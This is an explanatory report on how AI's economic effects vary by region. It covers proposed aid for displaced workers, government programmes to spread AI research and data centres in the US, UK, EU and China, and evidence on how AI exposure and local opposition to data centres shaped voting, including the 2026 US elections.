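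The direct aid in these early proposals is small. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes a Democratic bill with up to $90 million in grants for the workers AI affects most. If AI displaced only 1% of the 6.1 million highly exposed workers with the least capacity to adapt, the grants would come to less than $1,500 per displaced worker, compared with about $25,000 a year for a trainee in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

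Later proposals are larger and would make AI companies pay. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reports that Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, plans a tax on AI companies' revenue to fund retraining with a living stipend and health benefits. His plan would also subsidise state and local governments to employ displaced workers. These subsidies would be the most useful part for a town like Millden, because they would create jobs where private employers have none. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, also Democrats, have proposed other taxes on AI companies or their data centres, and Wyden would use some of the revenue for displaced workers.

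Third Way, a centrist think tank, backs federal wage insurance and better unemployment insurance, according to The Hill. An older plan from The Century Foundation would have opened Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to people who lose their jobs to technology, using a government list of affected occupations. Brookings describes proposals to have unemployment insurance replace more of a white-collar salary. That change would help laid-off programmers most, although many of them have savings, and would do little for a clerk whose new job pays less than her old one.

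A September 2026 bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The rates start at 2% and 3% and increase when unemployment rises above 5% (Fortune, 2026). The tax would raise more money when more people need help, which TAA's funding never did reliably. But if the trigger is the national unemployment rate, Millden could lose its largest employer without the tax rates changing.

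## Records of current programmes to spread AI activity

Most of these bills would help people after they lose their jobs, but governments are also running programmes to bring AI activity to more places. These programmes try to spread research and skilled jobs, computing power, or the use of AI by local firms and workers. Most are too new to have been evaluated. Their records mainly show plans and spending, so older programmes are the best guide to their likely effects.

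### Research and skilled jobs

The main US programme, Tech Hubs, funds groups of companies, universities and local agencies in regions that could become world leaders in a technology within ten years. Congress created it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and authorised $10 billion over five years, but must appropriate the money separately. The Economic Development Administration's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)* reports that by July 2026 Congress had appropriated just over $800 million, about 8% of the authorised amount.

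The agency named 31 hubs in October 2023 and awarded 12 of them a total of $504 million in July 2024. The other 19 got $500,000 each for planning. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration chose six more winners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew their awards in May because, according to his department, officials had relied on applications nearly a year old and had announced the awards before the money was available.

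The Economic Development Administration then offered $220 million in a new competition among the 19 unfunded hubs. It excluded basic research and required applicants to show that each project was a bargain for taxpayers. In July 2026 it chose six hubs, which will share $169 million. The agency's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) lists projects in critical minerals, nuclear reactors, quantum components, biological medicines, forest products and pharmaceuticals. It mentions AI only in the pharmaceutical project, in Virginia. Thirteen of the 31 hubs still have no main grant.

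Few results are available yet. Projects can last five years, and recipients must report outcomes as they go. In a round-up of news from the first 12 hubs, Nemecek mentions a new degree in quantum engineering at the Colorado School of Mines, developed with the local hub. The degree is a useful step, but it is too early to tell whether its graduates will stay in Colorado.

Earlier evidence suggests that Tech Hubs grants, which average $42 million in the first round and $28 million in the second, are too small to change a region. The American war plants that had lasting effects cost at least $10 million in wartime prices, or well over $100 million today. Tech Hubs grants could attract private money, and the programme chooses regions with existing strengths, which helped Italy's industrial areas. Even so, a grant is more likely to help some local firms than to raise wages across a metropolitan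 area.

The US National Science Foundation spreads AI research more directly, through AI institutes at universities. Muro and colleagues counted 19 in 2023, linked to 37 states and each receiving $4 million to $5 million a year. They want more institutes, and cite researchers who estimated that the return to society from Space Race research was above 20%. That is a good reason to fund research, but not necessarily in poorer regions, because the same researchers found that the local gains were about as large as those from other government spending.

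In 2017 Canada's federal government put C$125 million into a national AI strategy based on three institutes, in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton, where universities already had leading AI researchers. The 2024 budget promised another C$2.4 billion, mostly for computing power. The theory of clustering predicts that building on existing strengths will produce more research than an even spread of funding would, but also wider regional gaps.

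Edmonton, the smallest of the three cities, shows how hard it is to keep private employers. Google's AI company DeepMind opened a laboratory there in 2017 and closed it in 2023, but kept its offices in Montréal and Toronto. The closure was one company's decision during a round of layoffs, but a laboratory is easier to close in a city where few others depend on it.

### Computing power in Britain

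Britain has five AI Growth Zones, sites where the government makes it easier to build very large data centres. They are in Oxfordshire, north-east England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. A minister told Parliament that they were in areas that "once led the industrial revolution", according to Westminster Brief. That is true of Lanarkshire and South Wales but hardly of Oxfordshire, whose site at Culham is in one of Britain's strongest research areas.

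Electricity supply matters more than local need in choosing AI Growth Zones. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* explains that a site should be able to support at least 500 megawatts of AI equipment. Culham was attractive because a fusion experiment there had closed, leaving spare electrical capacity. Old industrial sites often have strong grid connections too, so the power requirement can coincidentally favour struggling places.

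Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* sets out the terms of the zones. Developers get faster grid connections, a more supportive planning system and, in some areas, help with electricity prices. English councils keep all the extra business rates, a tax on commercial property, for 25 years, but this does not apply to the three zones in Wales and Scotland. Each zone can also initially get up to £5 million for local research, start-ups and the use of AI by local firms. Five such grants would total £25 million, less than a thousandth of the £28.2 billion that the government expects companies to invest.

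The government expects more than 15,000 jobs, counting construction, permanent and supplier jobs together. Parallel Parliament's *CoreWeave* (2026), a written answer from the minister Kanishka Narayan, gives the early 2030s as the date for full delivery. Permanent jobs will probably be a small part of the total. Dods reports that a £10 billion campus in Northumberland should have 400 full-time jobs on site. At that rate, £28.2 billion would create about 1,100 such jobs. Foxglove, a campaign group, worked with the Financial Times to challenge the government's claim of 4,000 jobs for the Northumberland development.

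There seems to be no official count of the jobs created so far. Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) shows that when an MP asked for one in March 2026, Narayan gave the expected total and said that job creation would increase as building progressed. The government has said that it made no specific assumptions about where the indirect jobs would be, so the 15,000 cannot be divided between the host areas and the rest of the country.

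Planning records are easier to check. South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham, approved one relevant project in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside, in the north-east zone, approved ten, up from four, but many of those applications predated the zone. Elsewhere, a £300 million financing package is paying for an expanded data centre and a second one in Lanarkshire, and the cloud company Nebius has agreed to install AI equipment at a campus in Newport, South Wales. There is little sign so far that the zones have sped up building, though it is too early to call them a failure.

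Studies of American data centres suggest modest local gains, mostly near cities that already have contractors and engineers. Extra tax revenue is likely to be worth more to residents than jobs, so the business-rate rule is probably the most valuable local term in the package. The councils will gain less if companies would have built in the same places without the zones, because the councils would have collected their usual share of business rates anyway.

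### The European Union's gigafactories

The EU plans up to seven "gigafactories", which are data centres large enough to train the biggest AI models. Public money would cover up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, will choose the winners.

| | Smaller gigafactories | Larger gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
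| Advanced processors at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Advanced processors when complete | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for each in the first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money for each in the second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The EU's share is €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second, and national governments must at least match it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that only the first €1 billion is committed. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Governments will mostly pay by buying computing time once a site is running, so the companies have to finance construction themselves. EuroHPC has not yet chosen any sites. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial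 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), it moved the deadline for the smaller sites to February because some countries had not finished their budgets.

Regional need is not among the criteria for choosing AI gigafactory sites. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lists technical quality, the effect on Europe's AI industry, Europe's independence in technology and the strength of the business plan. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides, adds points for more processors and lower prices. A poor region with cheap electricity could therefore win, but it would get no credit for being poor. The EU's regional funds, by contrast, favour poorer regions.

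National governments cannot steer a project towards a struggling area. According to EuroHPC JU, they have no role in the selection, and a country that has promised money must pay wherever in its territory the winning site is. A country that promises nothing cannot host a subsidised site. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists ten countries as full participants, including Greece, Portugal and Poland as well as Germany and France. Bulgaria, one of the EU's poorest members, has not signed the agreement, but neither has the Netherlands.

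The same regulation lets governments pay their share out of EU regional funds, so money intended to reduce regional gaps could pay for a site that officials chose without considering those gaps. Whether this harms poorer regions depends on what the money would otherwise have bought. A region that gives up a technical college for computing time would probably be worse off, because data centres bring few permanent jobs.

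The gigafactories could still help firms far from any site, because people can use the computers over the internet. The regulation makes the EU's share of computing time free for small and growing companies' private innovation work. A start-up in a poor region could train a model without moving or paying a cloud company, if its staff knew how. Users' locations may matter more for regional policy than the locations of the gigafactories.

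### China's western data centres

China has tried to move computing to poorer regions on a much larger scale. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme, launched in 2022, created eight computing hubs with ten clusters of data centres. Four of the hubs are inland, in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where electricity and land are cheap. These four are meant to process data for the crowded cities of the east. This works for storing files or training models, but less well for services that need an instant response.

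Chinese officials said in 2024 that about 63% of the racks in the eight hubs were filled, while Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. These figures can both be true because a rack is filled once machines are installed in it, even if they are idle most of the time. Reuters also reported that the government planned a national network to sell the surplus capacity.

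When a government chooses sites for computing before there are customers, the main risk is low use. Buildings and power lines may last long enough for demand to arrive, as dams did in the Tennessee Valley, but AI processors become outdated within a few years. The EU's plan to pay for computing time reduces this risk because private investors lose money if a site goes unused.

### Skills and the use of AI

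American states have mostly concentrated on workers and local firms. In July 2026 the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership* described a $1 million fund to help states with AI and jobs, a small sum for 50 states. A working group of governors' advisers has been preparing a guide on AI and work for newly elected governors. In November the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) made bipartisan recommendations on safety, innovation and the division of powers between the states and Washington. States are also adding rules. *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) reports that California's governor ordered closer oversight of AI in September and that Virginia's governor tightened standards for data centres.

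Brookings' *How new governors and legislators can ready their states*, published in November 2026, advises states to build their AI economies on workforce skills, adoption by industry and strong physical infrastructure. Earlier evidence supports each under certain conditions.

Training helps a place only if local employers have vacancies, so general AI courses in Millden may just prepare people to leave. Infrastructure has the best long-run record, but a power line that serves only one data centre would be little use to other employers.

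Help with adopting AI is cheap, and states can offer it almost anywhere. In 2025 the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed AI "extension programs", in which advisers help small firms use the technology. Timothy Bartik found that advice to small manufacturers costs less per job than tax breaks, which is a good sign for this idea. The federal government has also supported adoption on a larger scale, granting more than $65 million to a Georgia coalition that promotes AI in manufacturing.

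But firms can also use such advice to cut staff. Bartik's evidence comes from small manufacturers, who mostly sell outside their town, so it is weak evidence about offices whose work AI could replace. States would get more local jobs per dollar by offering advice first to small firms that could expand their sales.

### The argument for supporting existing hubs

Enrico Moretti's research on inventors gives the best reason to leave AI research where it is. He found that inventors who move to a city with more people in their field produce more and better patents. He estimates that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year if the inventors in each field were spread evenly across cities. Muro and colleagues report his finding that ten cities have 70% of the country's computer science inventors, so spreading them evenly would mean moving a great many people.

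Moretti's results imply that doubling the size of a cluster raises each inventor's output by roughly 5%. Suppose Larkport has 6,400 AI researchers and the government moves a laboratory of 100 to Millden, where there are no others. Larkport's cluster is 64 times the size of the new one, which is six doublings, so the researchers who move would produce about a quarter less. Everyone who would have used the discoveries they no longer make would lose too, including Millden's own hospital and schools. On this view, the government should let the hubs grow, tax their gains and use the revenue to help people elsewhere.

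Cerrato and Filippucci's model of Italy gives a similar result, with equal spending per person bringing larger net benefits than concentrating the money on the South.

The argument for concentration is strong for advanced research but weaker for everything else. Data centres gain little from being near researchers, and a small factory needs an adviser who can visit it. The patents Moretti studied also predate generative AI, so researchers today may gain more or less from being close together. Muro and colleagues argue that concentration narrows the range of research and drains talent from other regions, but they do not measure the harm.

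The case for the hubs also depends on two things governments have often failed to do. The hubs would have to build enough homes for newcomers, or much of the gain would go to landlords. Governments would also have to collect some of the gain and send it to places like Millden. TAA reached only a minority of workers who lost their jobs to imports, so people in such places have reason to doubt the money would arrive.

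## Election results, polls and local votes on AI

People who expect little from AI or from government aid can vote for candidates who promise to restrict AI or tax it. Economists have measured how earlier regional losses changed votes. There is much less evidence for AI, mainly some comparisons of counties, opinion polls, and the US elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and dozens of towns voted against data centres.

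### How imports, robots and spending cuts changed votes

*Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, extended the research on Chinese imports from jobs to elections. Between 2000 and 2016, US areas more exposed to these imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates and became more likely to send a Republican to Congress. Conservative Republicans gained in mostly white areas and liberal Democrats gained where minorities were the majority, in both cases at the expense of moderate Democrats. In a separate note on 2016, the same economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if Chinese competition had grown half as much.

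Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen reached the same conclusion about robots in *Political machinery* (2018). They estimate that Clinton would have won those three states if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election. Both calculations can be right because Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so removing even a modest influence in his favor would have reversed the result. They are better evidence of how close the election was than of how much trade or robots matter to voters.

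Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in *We Were the Robots* (2018) that Western European regions where industry adopted more robots moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties. Cuts in public spending seem to have had a similar effect. *The Political Costs of Austerity*, by Ricardo Duque Gabriel, Mathias Klein and Ana Sofia Pessoa, covers more than 200 European elections and estimates that a 1% cut in a region's public spending raised the vote share of extreme parties by about 3 percentage points. Thiemo Fetzer argues in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) that without the welfare cuts that began in 2010, Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union. Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, so a small effect would have been enough to change the result.

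If AI causes job losses, tax revenue could fall and lead to spending cuts. Voters might then react to closed libraries as well as to the layoffs.

Researchers disagree about what these voters were reacting to. *The revenge of the places that don't matter* (Rodríguez-Pose, 2018) attributes the rise of populism more to the long decline of particular places than to the poverty of particular people. On this view, a comfortable pensioner in a declining town may vote in protest while a poor tenant in a thriving city does not. Others put more weight on attitudes to immigration and cultural change. The two accounts overlap, because workers tend to blame trade and immigration for their insecurity even when automation is a large part of the cause, according to research reviewed in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025).

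Migration is a third possible explanation. If young graduates leave a declining town, the remaining voters are older and less educated, so the town's vote can shift even if nobody changes their mind.

### Whether aid changes votes

In *Paying Off Populism* (2024), Robert Gold and Jakob Lehr compared regions on either side of the income threshold for the EU's most generous regional aid. They found that the aid lowered the vote share of right-wing populist parties by 2 to 3 percentage points, a relative drop of 15% to 20%, but did not affect support for left-wing populists.

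Evidence from the Brexit referendum is less encouraging. In *It's not about the money* (2020), Riccardo Crescenzi, Marco Di Cataldo and Mara Giua compared British areas on either side of the boundaries of EU-funded regions. They found that EU funding reduced the Leave vote only where the local labour market had also improved, which suggests that voters respond to better job prospects rather than to funding alone.

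American tariffs suggest the opposite. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson, found that the Trump administration's 2018 and 2019 tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and that other countries' retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Yet residents of the protected areas became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and to elect Republicans to Congress. They may have been rewarding a president who took their side, or they may have believed that the jobs were coming.

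The tariff result suggests that governments may have poor political incentives when they choose AI policies. A government could win votes in Millden by banning automatic claims software even if the ban saved no clerks' jobs, while wage insurance that worked might win it no votes because few voters would notice.

### AI exposure and the Democratic vote

Areas hit by imports and robots later moved towards the Republicans, but AI exposure is highest in places that already vote Democratic. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) scored each US county by its mix of occupations, using data on how people use Claude and counting automation twice as heavily as assistance. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, although most US counties voted Republican. Those 62 had 75% of the 100 counties' population.

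States show a similar pattern. Massachusetts, New York and California have exposure scores of 13% to 17%, compared with 10% to 11% in Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states, but both voted for Trump in 2024.

Muro and colleagues attribute the correlation to the kind of work people do. Programmers, analysts and marketing staff live in cities, and cities voted Democratic long before ChatGPT. The researchers still expect the most Democratic counties to become "hotbeds" of agitated voters, though in most of those counties these workers had not yet lost their jobs.

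### When AI brings jobs

Antoniades and colleagues tried to go beyond correlation by comparing how 2,715 counties voted in 2020 and 2024. For each county, they measured the increase in the share of each occupation's job advertisements that ask for AI skills, weighted by the county's mix of occupations in about 2009. Where this measure was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share was 3.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Democrats lost the 2024 election, so this means they did less badly in such counties.

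They offer two reasons. In strongly Republican counties, where the gain was about 5 points, moderate voters seem to have rewarded President Biden for a good local job market. Surveys support this, since moderates in counties with more AI hiring reported less unemployment and approved of Biden more. In strongly Democratic counties, where the gain was about 2 points, AI hiring seems to have attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

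The size of the effect is hard to believe. A standard deviation is only 0.1 percentage points of job advertisements, or one more AI advertisement in every thousand, yet it is estimated to have moved 34 votes in every thousand. AI advertisements were probably growing in counties that were doing well in other ways, which could also have affected votes. The design does not fully remove this problem, because Antoniades and colleagues use the change in each county's own advertisements, whereas an ordinary shift-share study would use national changes. They do control for education, earlier trade and robot shocks, and the pandemic, and they report no similar effect between 2016 and 2020.

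The result also comes from a single pair of elections with a Democrat in the White House. If voters were rewarding the president's party, the same hiring would have helped Republicans under a Republican president. Antoniades and colleagues cite a study that found the fracking boom doubled the chance of a Republican unseating a Democrat. If newcomers with degrees explain the gain, it should last regardless of who is president. The 2028 election will be the first real test of these two explanations.

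### The "Wired Belt"

Tufts University's Digital Planet uses the term "Wired Belts" for places where AI could cause office workers losses like those of factory workers in the Rust Belt. *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses this idea to explain why allies of New York's democratic socialist mayor won a string of Democratic primaries in June 2026. Because Manhattan is among the most AI-exposed counties in the country, Lichtenberg concludes that anxious professionals were voting out of frustration.

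That is a guess, since no poll of those voters links their choice to their jobs, and the county figures can't show such a link. New York also has very high rents, and Mamdani's supporters could be angry about those without ever having thought about AI.

The reason is that a pattern between places can run in the opposite direction to the pattern between people. Suppose the two invented towns voted like this:

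| | Share of voters in exposed jobs | Democratic vote among exposed workers | Democratic vote among others | Democratic vote in the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkport | 50% | 52% | 68% | 60% |
| Millden | 30% | 33% | 43% | 40% |

The more exposed town is more Democratic, but in both towns the exposed workers are less Democratic than their neighbours. A researcher who saw only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that exposed workers are more Democratic. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, and researchers can avoid it by surveying individuals.

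Surveys of individuals give limited support to the Wired Belt idea. Research by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, which Muro and colleagues cite, found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI and to have exposed jobs. But people who use AI every day may like it. In a February 2026 poll, 48% of likely voters were favourable to AI and 46% were unfavourable. Demand for regulation is broader. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports a survey in which 53% of Republicans and 73% of independents wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Neither party had earned much trust on AI. In another poll, 20% of Americans preferred the Republicans on the issue and 19% preferred the Democrats.

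The two positions describe different stages of AI's effect on jobs. Antoniades and colleagues studied places where AI was creating jobs, while the Wired Belt is a forecast of what happens when AI removes them. San Francisco has had both gains and losses, so its voters could reward the governing party for the gains and punish it for the losses.

### The revolt against data centres

Opposition to AI has so far been clearest in the places that host data centres. In April 2026 residents of Port Washington, a Wisconsin town of about 12,000 people where a data centre campus was already planned, voted to require their own approval for future tax incentives. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes this as apparently the first municipal vote of its kind in the country. Ballotpedia (2026) counted four local measures decided by 11 August,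 all in favour of tighter limits.

On 3 November, 41 local measures were on ballots in ten states, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions in all but one. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, such as Granville and Urbana, banned them outright. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) identifies the exception as Harwood, North Dakota, and puts the combined vote against development at 77%. Other counts differ slightly, with as many as 13 states or two industry victories, but the overall result is the same.

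Those 41 places were not a random sample, because citizens started more than half of the measures and people collect signatures where they expect to win. Polls of whole populations are better evidence that opposition to data centres is widespread. In October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* reports that 69% of Wisconsin voters, including 62% of Republicans, thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits. Exit polls in November found large majorities against having a data centre nearby, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that most Republicans agreed but still voted for Republican candidates.

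This is partly because residents of a town that refuses a data centre can still use AI over the internet, so they give up only a few permanent jobs and the tax revenue. For Millden, the $15.7 million a year that a $1 billion site would pay at Loudoun County's tax rates comes to about $390 for each of 40,000 residents. That is worth having, but residents may not trust officials to pass it on. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in El Paso says rural Texans saw the same people who were closing their schools for lack of money give billions to data centres. In Memphis, Black-led groups have fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site, and Mahoney connects the November votes to their older demand for a say in what is built near them.

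Local bans on data centres cannot fix high electricity prices, which voters complain about most. If a town refuses a data centre and the developer builds it in the next county, both places pay the higher cost of the shared grid, but only the neighbour gets the taxes. Residents who care about their bills therefore have to turn to state regulators, governors or Congress.

Georgia's voters elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, when data centres' effect on bills was a central issue. They won a third in November 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996.

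In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. S&P Global (2026) describes a federal bill with similar aims that would let residents approve or reject projects locally, end taxpayer subsidies, protect electricity customers, and require AI's wealth to be shared with the public.

### How many votes AI decided

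The answer depends heavily on the question that pollsters asked.

| Poll, autumn 2026 | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
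| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the first of these polls, in which 22% named the economy, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Cygnal figure comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and the exit poll comes from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

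The numbers are compatible, since a voter whose electricity bill has doubled might name the cost of living as her main issue and also call data centres a major factor. But people are more likely to agree that an issue matters when asked about it on its own, and a voter can call ten issues "major". The 56% therefore overstates how many votes AI changed, and the 1% doesn't capture AI's influence on other concerns.

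Democrats in more than 130 federal and state races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger with helping the party win.

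However, Democrats also won in places where data centres were not a major issue, in what may be their best result since Watergate. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centres, so that the issue no longer separated the candidates. Democrats may also have used the issue most in their hardest races.

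The most convincing judgement comes from Hashim (2026), who thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer). The results of campaign spending call for the same caution. AI-focused groups spent $72.3 million, and all 11 candidates opposed by two populist groups lost, but in a landslide it is hard to say how many would have lost anyway.

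### From local grievances to AI rules

Regional differences can affect AI policy even if few people vote on AI, because local voters and officials control things that AI companies need. So far, the evidence is strongest for land and electricity.

| Route | What had happened by November 2026 | What people predict or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Control of land and power | More than 30 towns restricted data centres, and Democrats won control of Georgia's utility regulator | Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned US capacity growth |
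| Legislators' local interests | Candidates in both parties campaigned against data centres | Hashim expects Congress to pass strict safety rules for advanced AI in early 2027 |
| Federal and state authority | President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws | Hashim expects a federal law that overrides fewer state rules than earlier drafts |
| A share of the revenue | Port Washington's voters gained a say over tax incentives | New York's governor promised to tax data centres more |

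A single town's ban on data centres hardly affects AI development, because developers can build elsewhere. It could steer them towards poorer places that are less able to refuse. A statewide pause would matter much more, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for one. Maine's previous governor vetoed a moratorium, so the change of governor may be enough for one to take effect there. How much a statewide pause would slow AI development depends on whether companies can find electricity in other states or abroad.

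Members of Congress have different local reasons to care about AI. A member from a hub may want to protect AI companies' investment and also help laid-off programmers. One from an insurance town will worry about clerks, and one from a rural district about land, water and utility bills. All three might support "regulating AI" but disagree about a particular bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the Democrats to divide for a related reason, which is that many different kinds of Democrat won and they agree little on what to do.

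Data centres are easier to campaign against than automation because people can picket a building but not the software that replaces a claims clerk. Ohio's new senator, Sherrod Brown, called his opponent "the face of data centers". Politicians may therefore regulate data centres before they help displaced workers, although losing office jobs could do more damage to many towns.

Washington and the states disagree about who may write AI rules. Many AI companies want one federal law that overrides state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump's order defied voters in Republican and Democratic states alike, from South Dakota to California. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thought the best time to pass AI legislation would be just after the midterms, before the next primaries begin. If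 Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and then the president's signature. Hashim thinks Trump could sign but says nothing is certain. A federal law that overrode state rules on AI models would leave towns in control of zoning unless it also covered zoning, so pre-emption alone would not end local opposition to data centres.

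Demands for a share of the revenue may be the easiest to settle, because they ask companies to pay, not to leave. Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's governorship in 2025 after arguing that data centres should "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media, and the state has since taxed their power use. In Texas, senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption whose cost is approaching $3.3 billion, though state legislators would have to make that change. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, an official who negotiates with developers says that giving away the tax revenue removes the main reason to want a data centre.

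It is unknown whether money would change voters' minds. The European evidence suggests that aid reduces discontent where people notice an improvement in their own area, so a visible property tax cut or a reopened school might persuade residents more than a payment into the state budget, but only in the counties with data centres.
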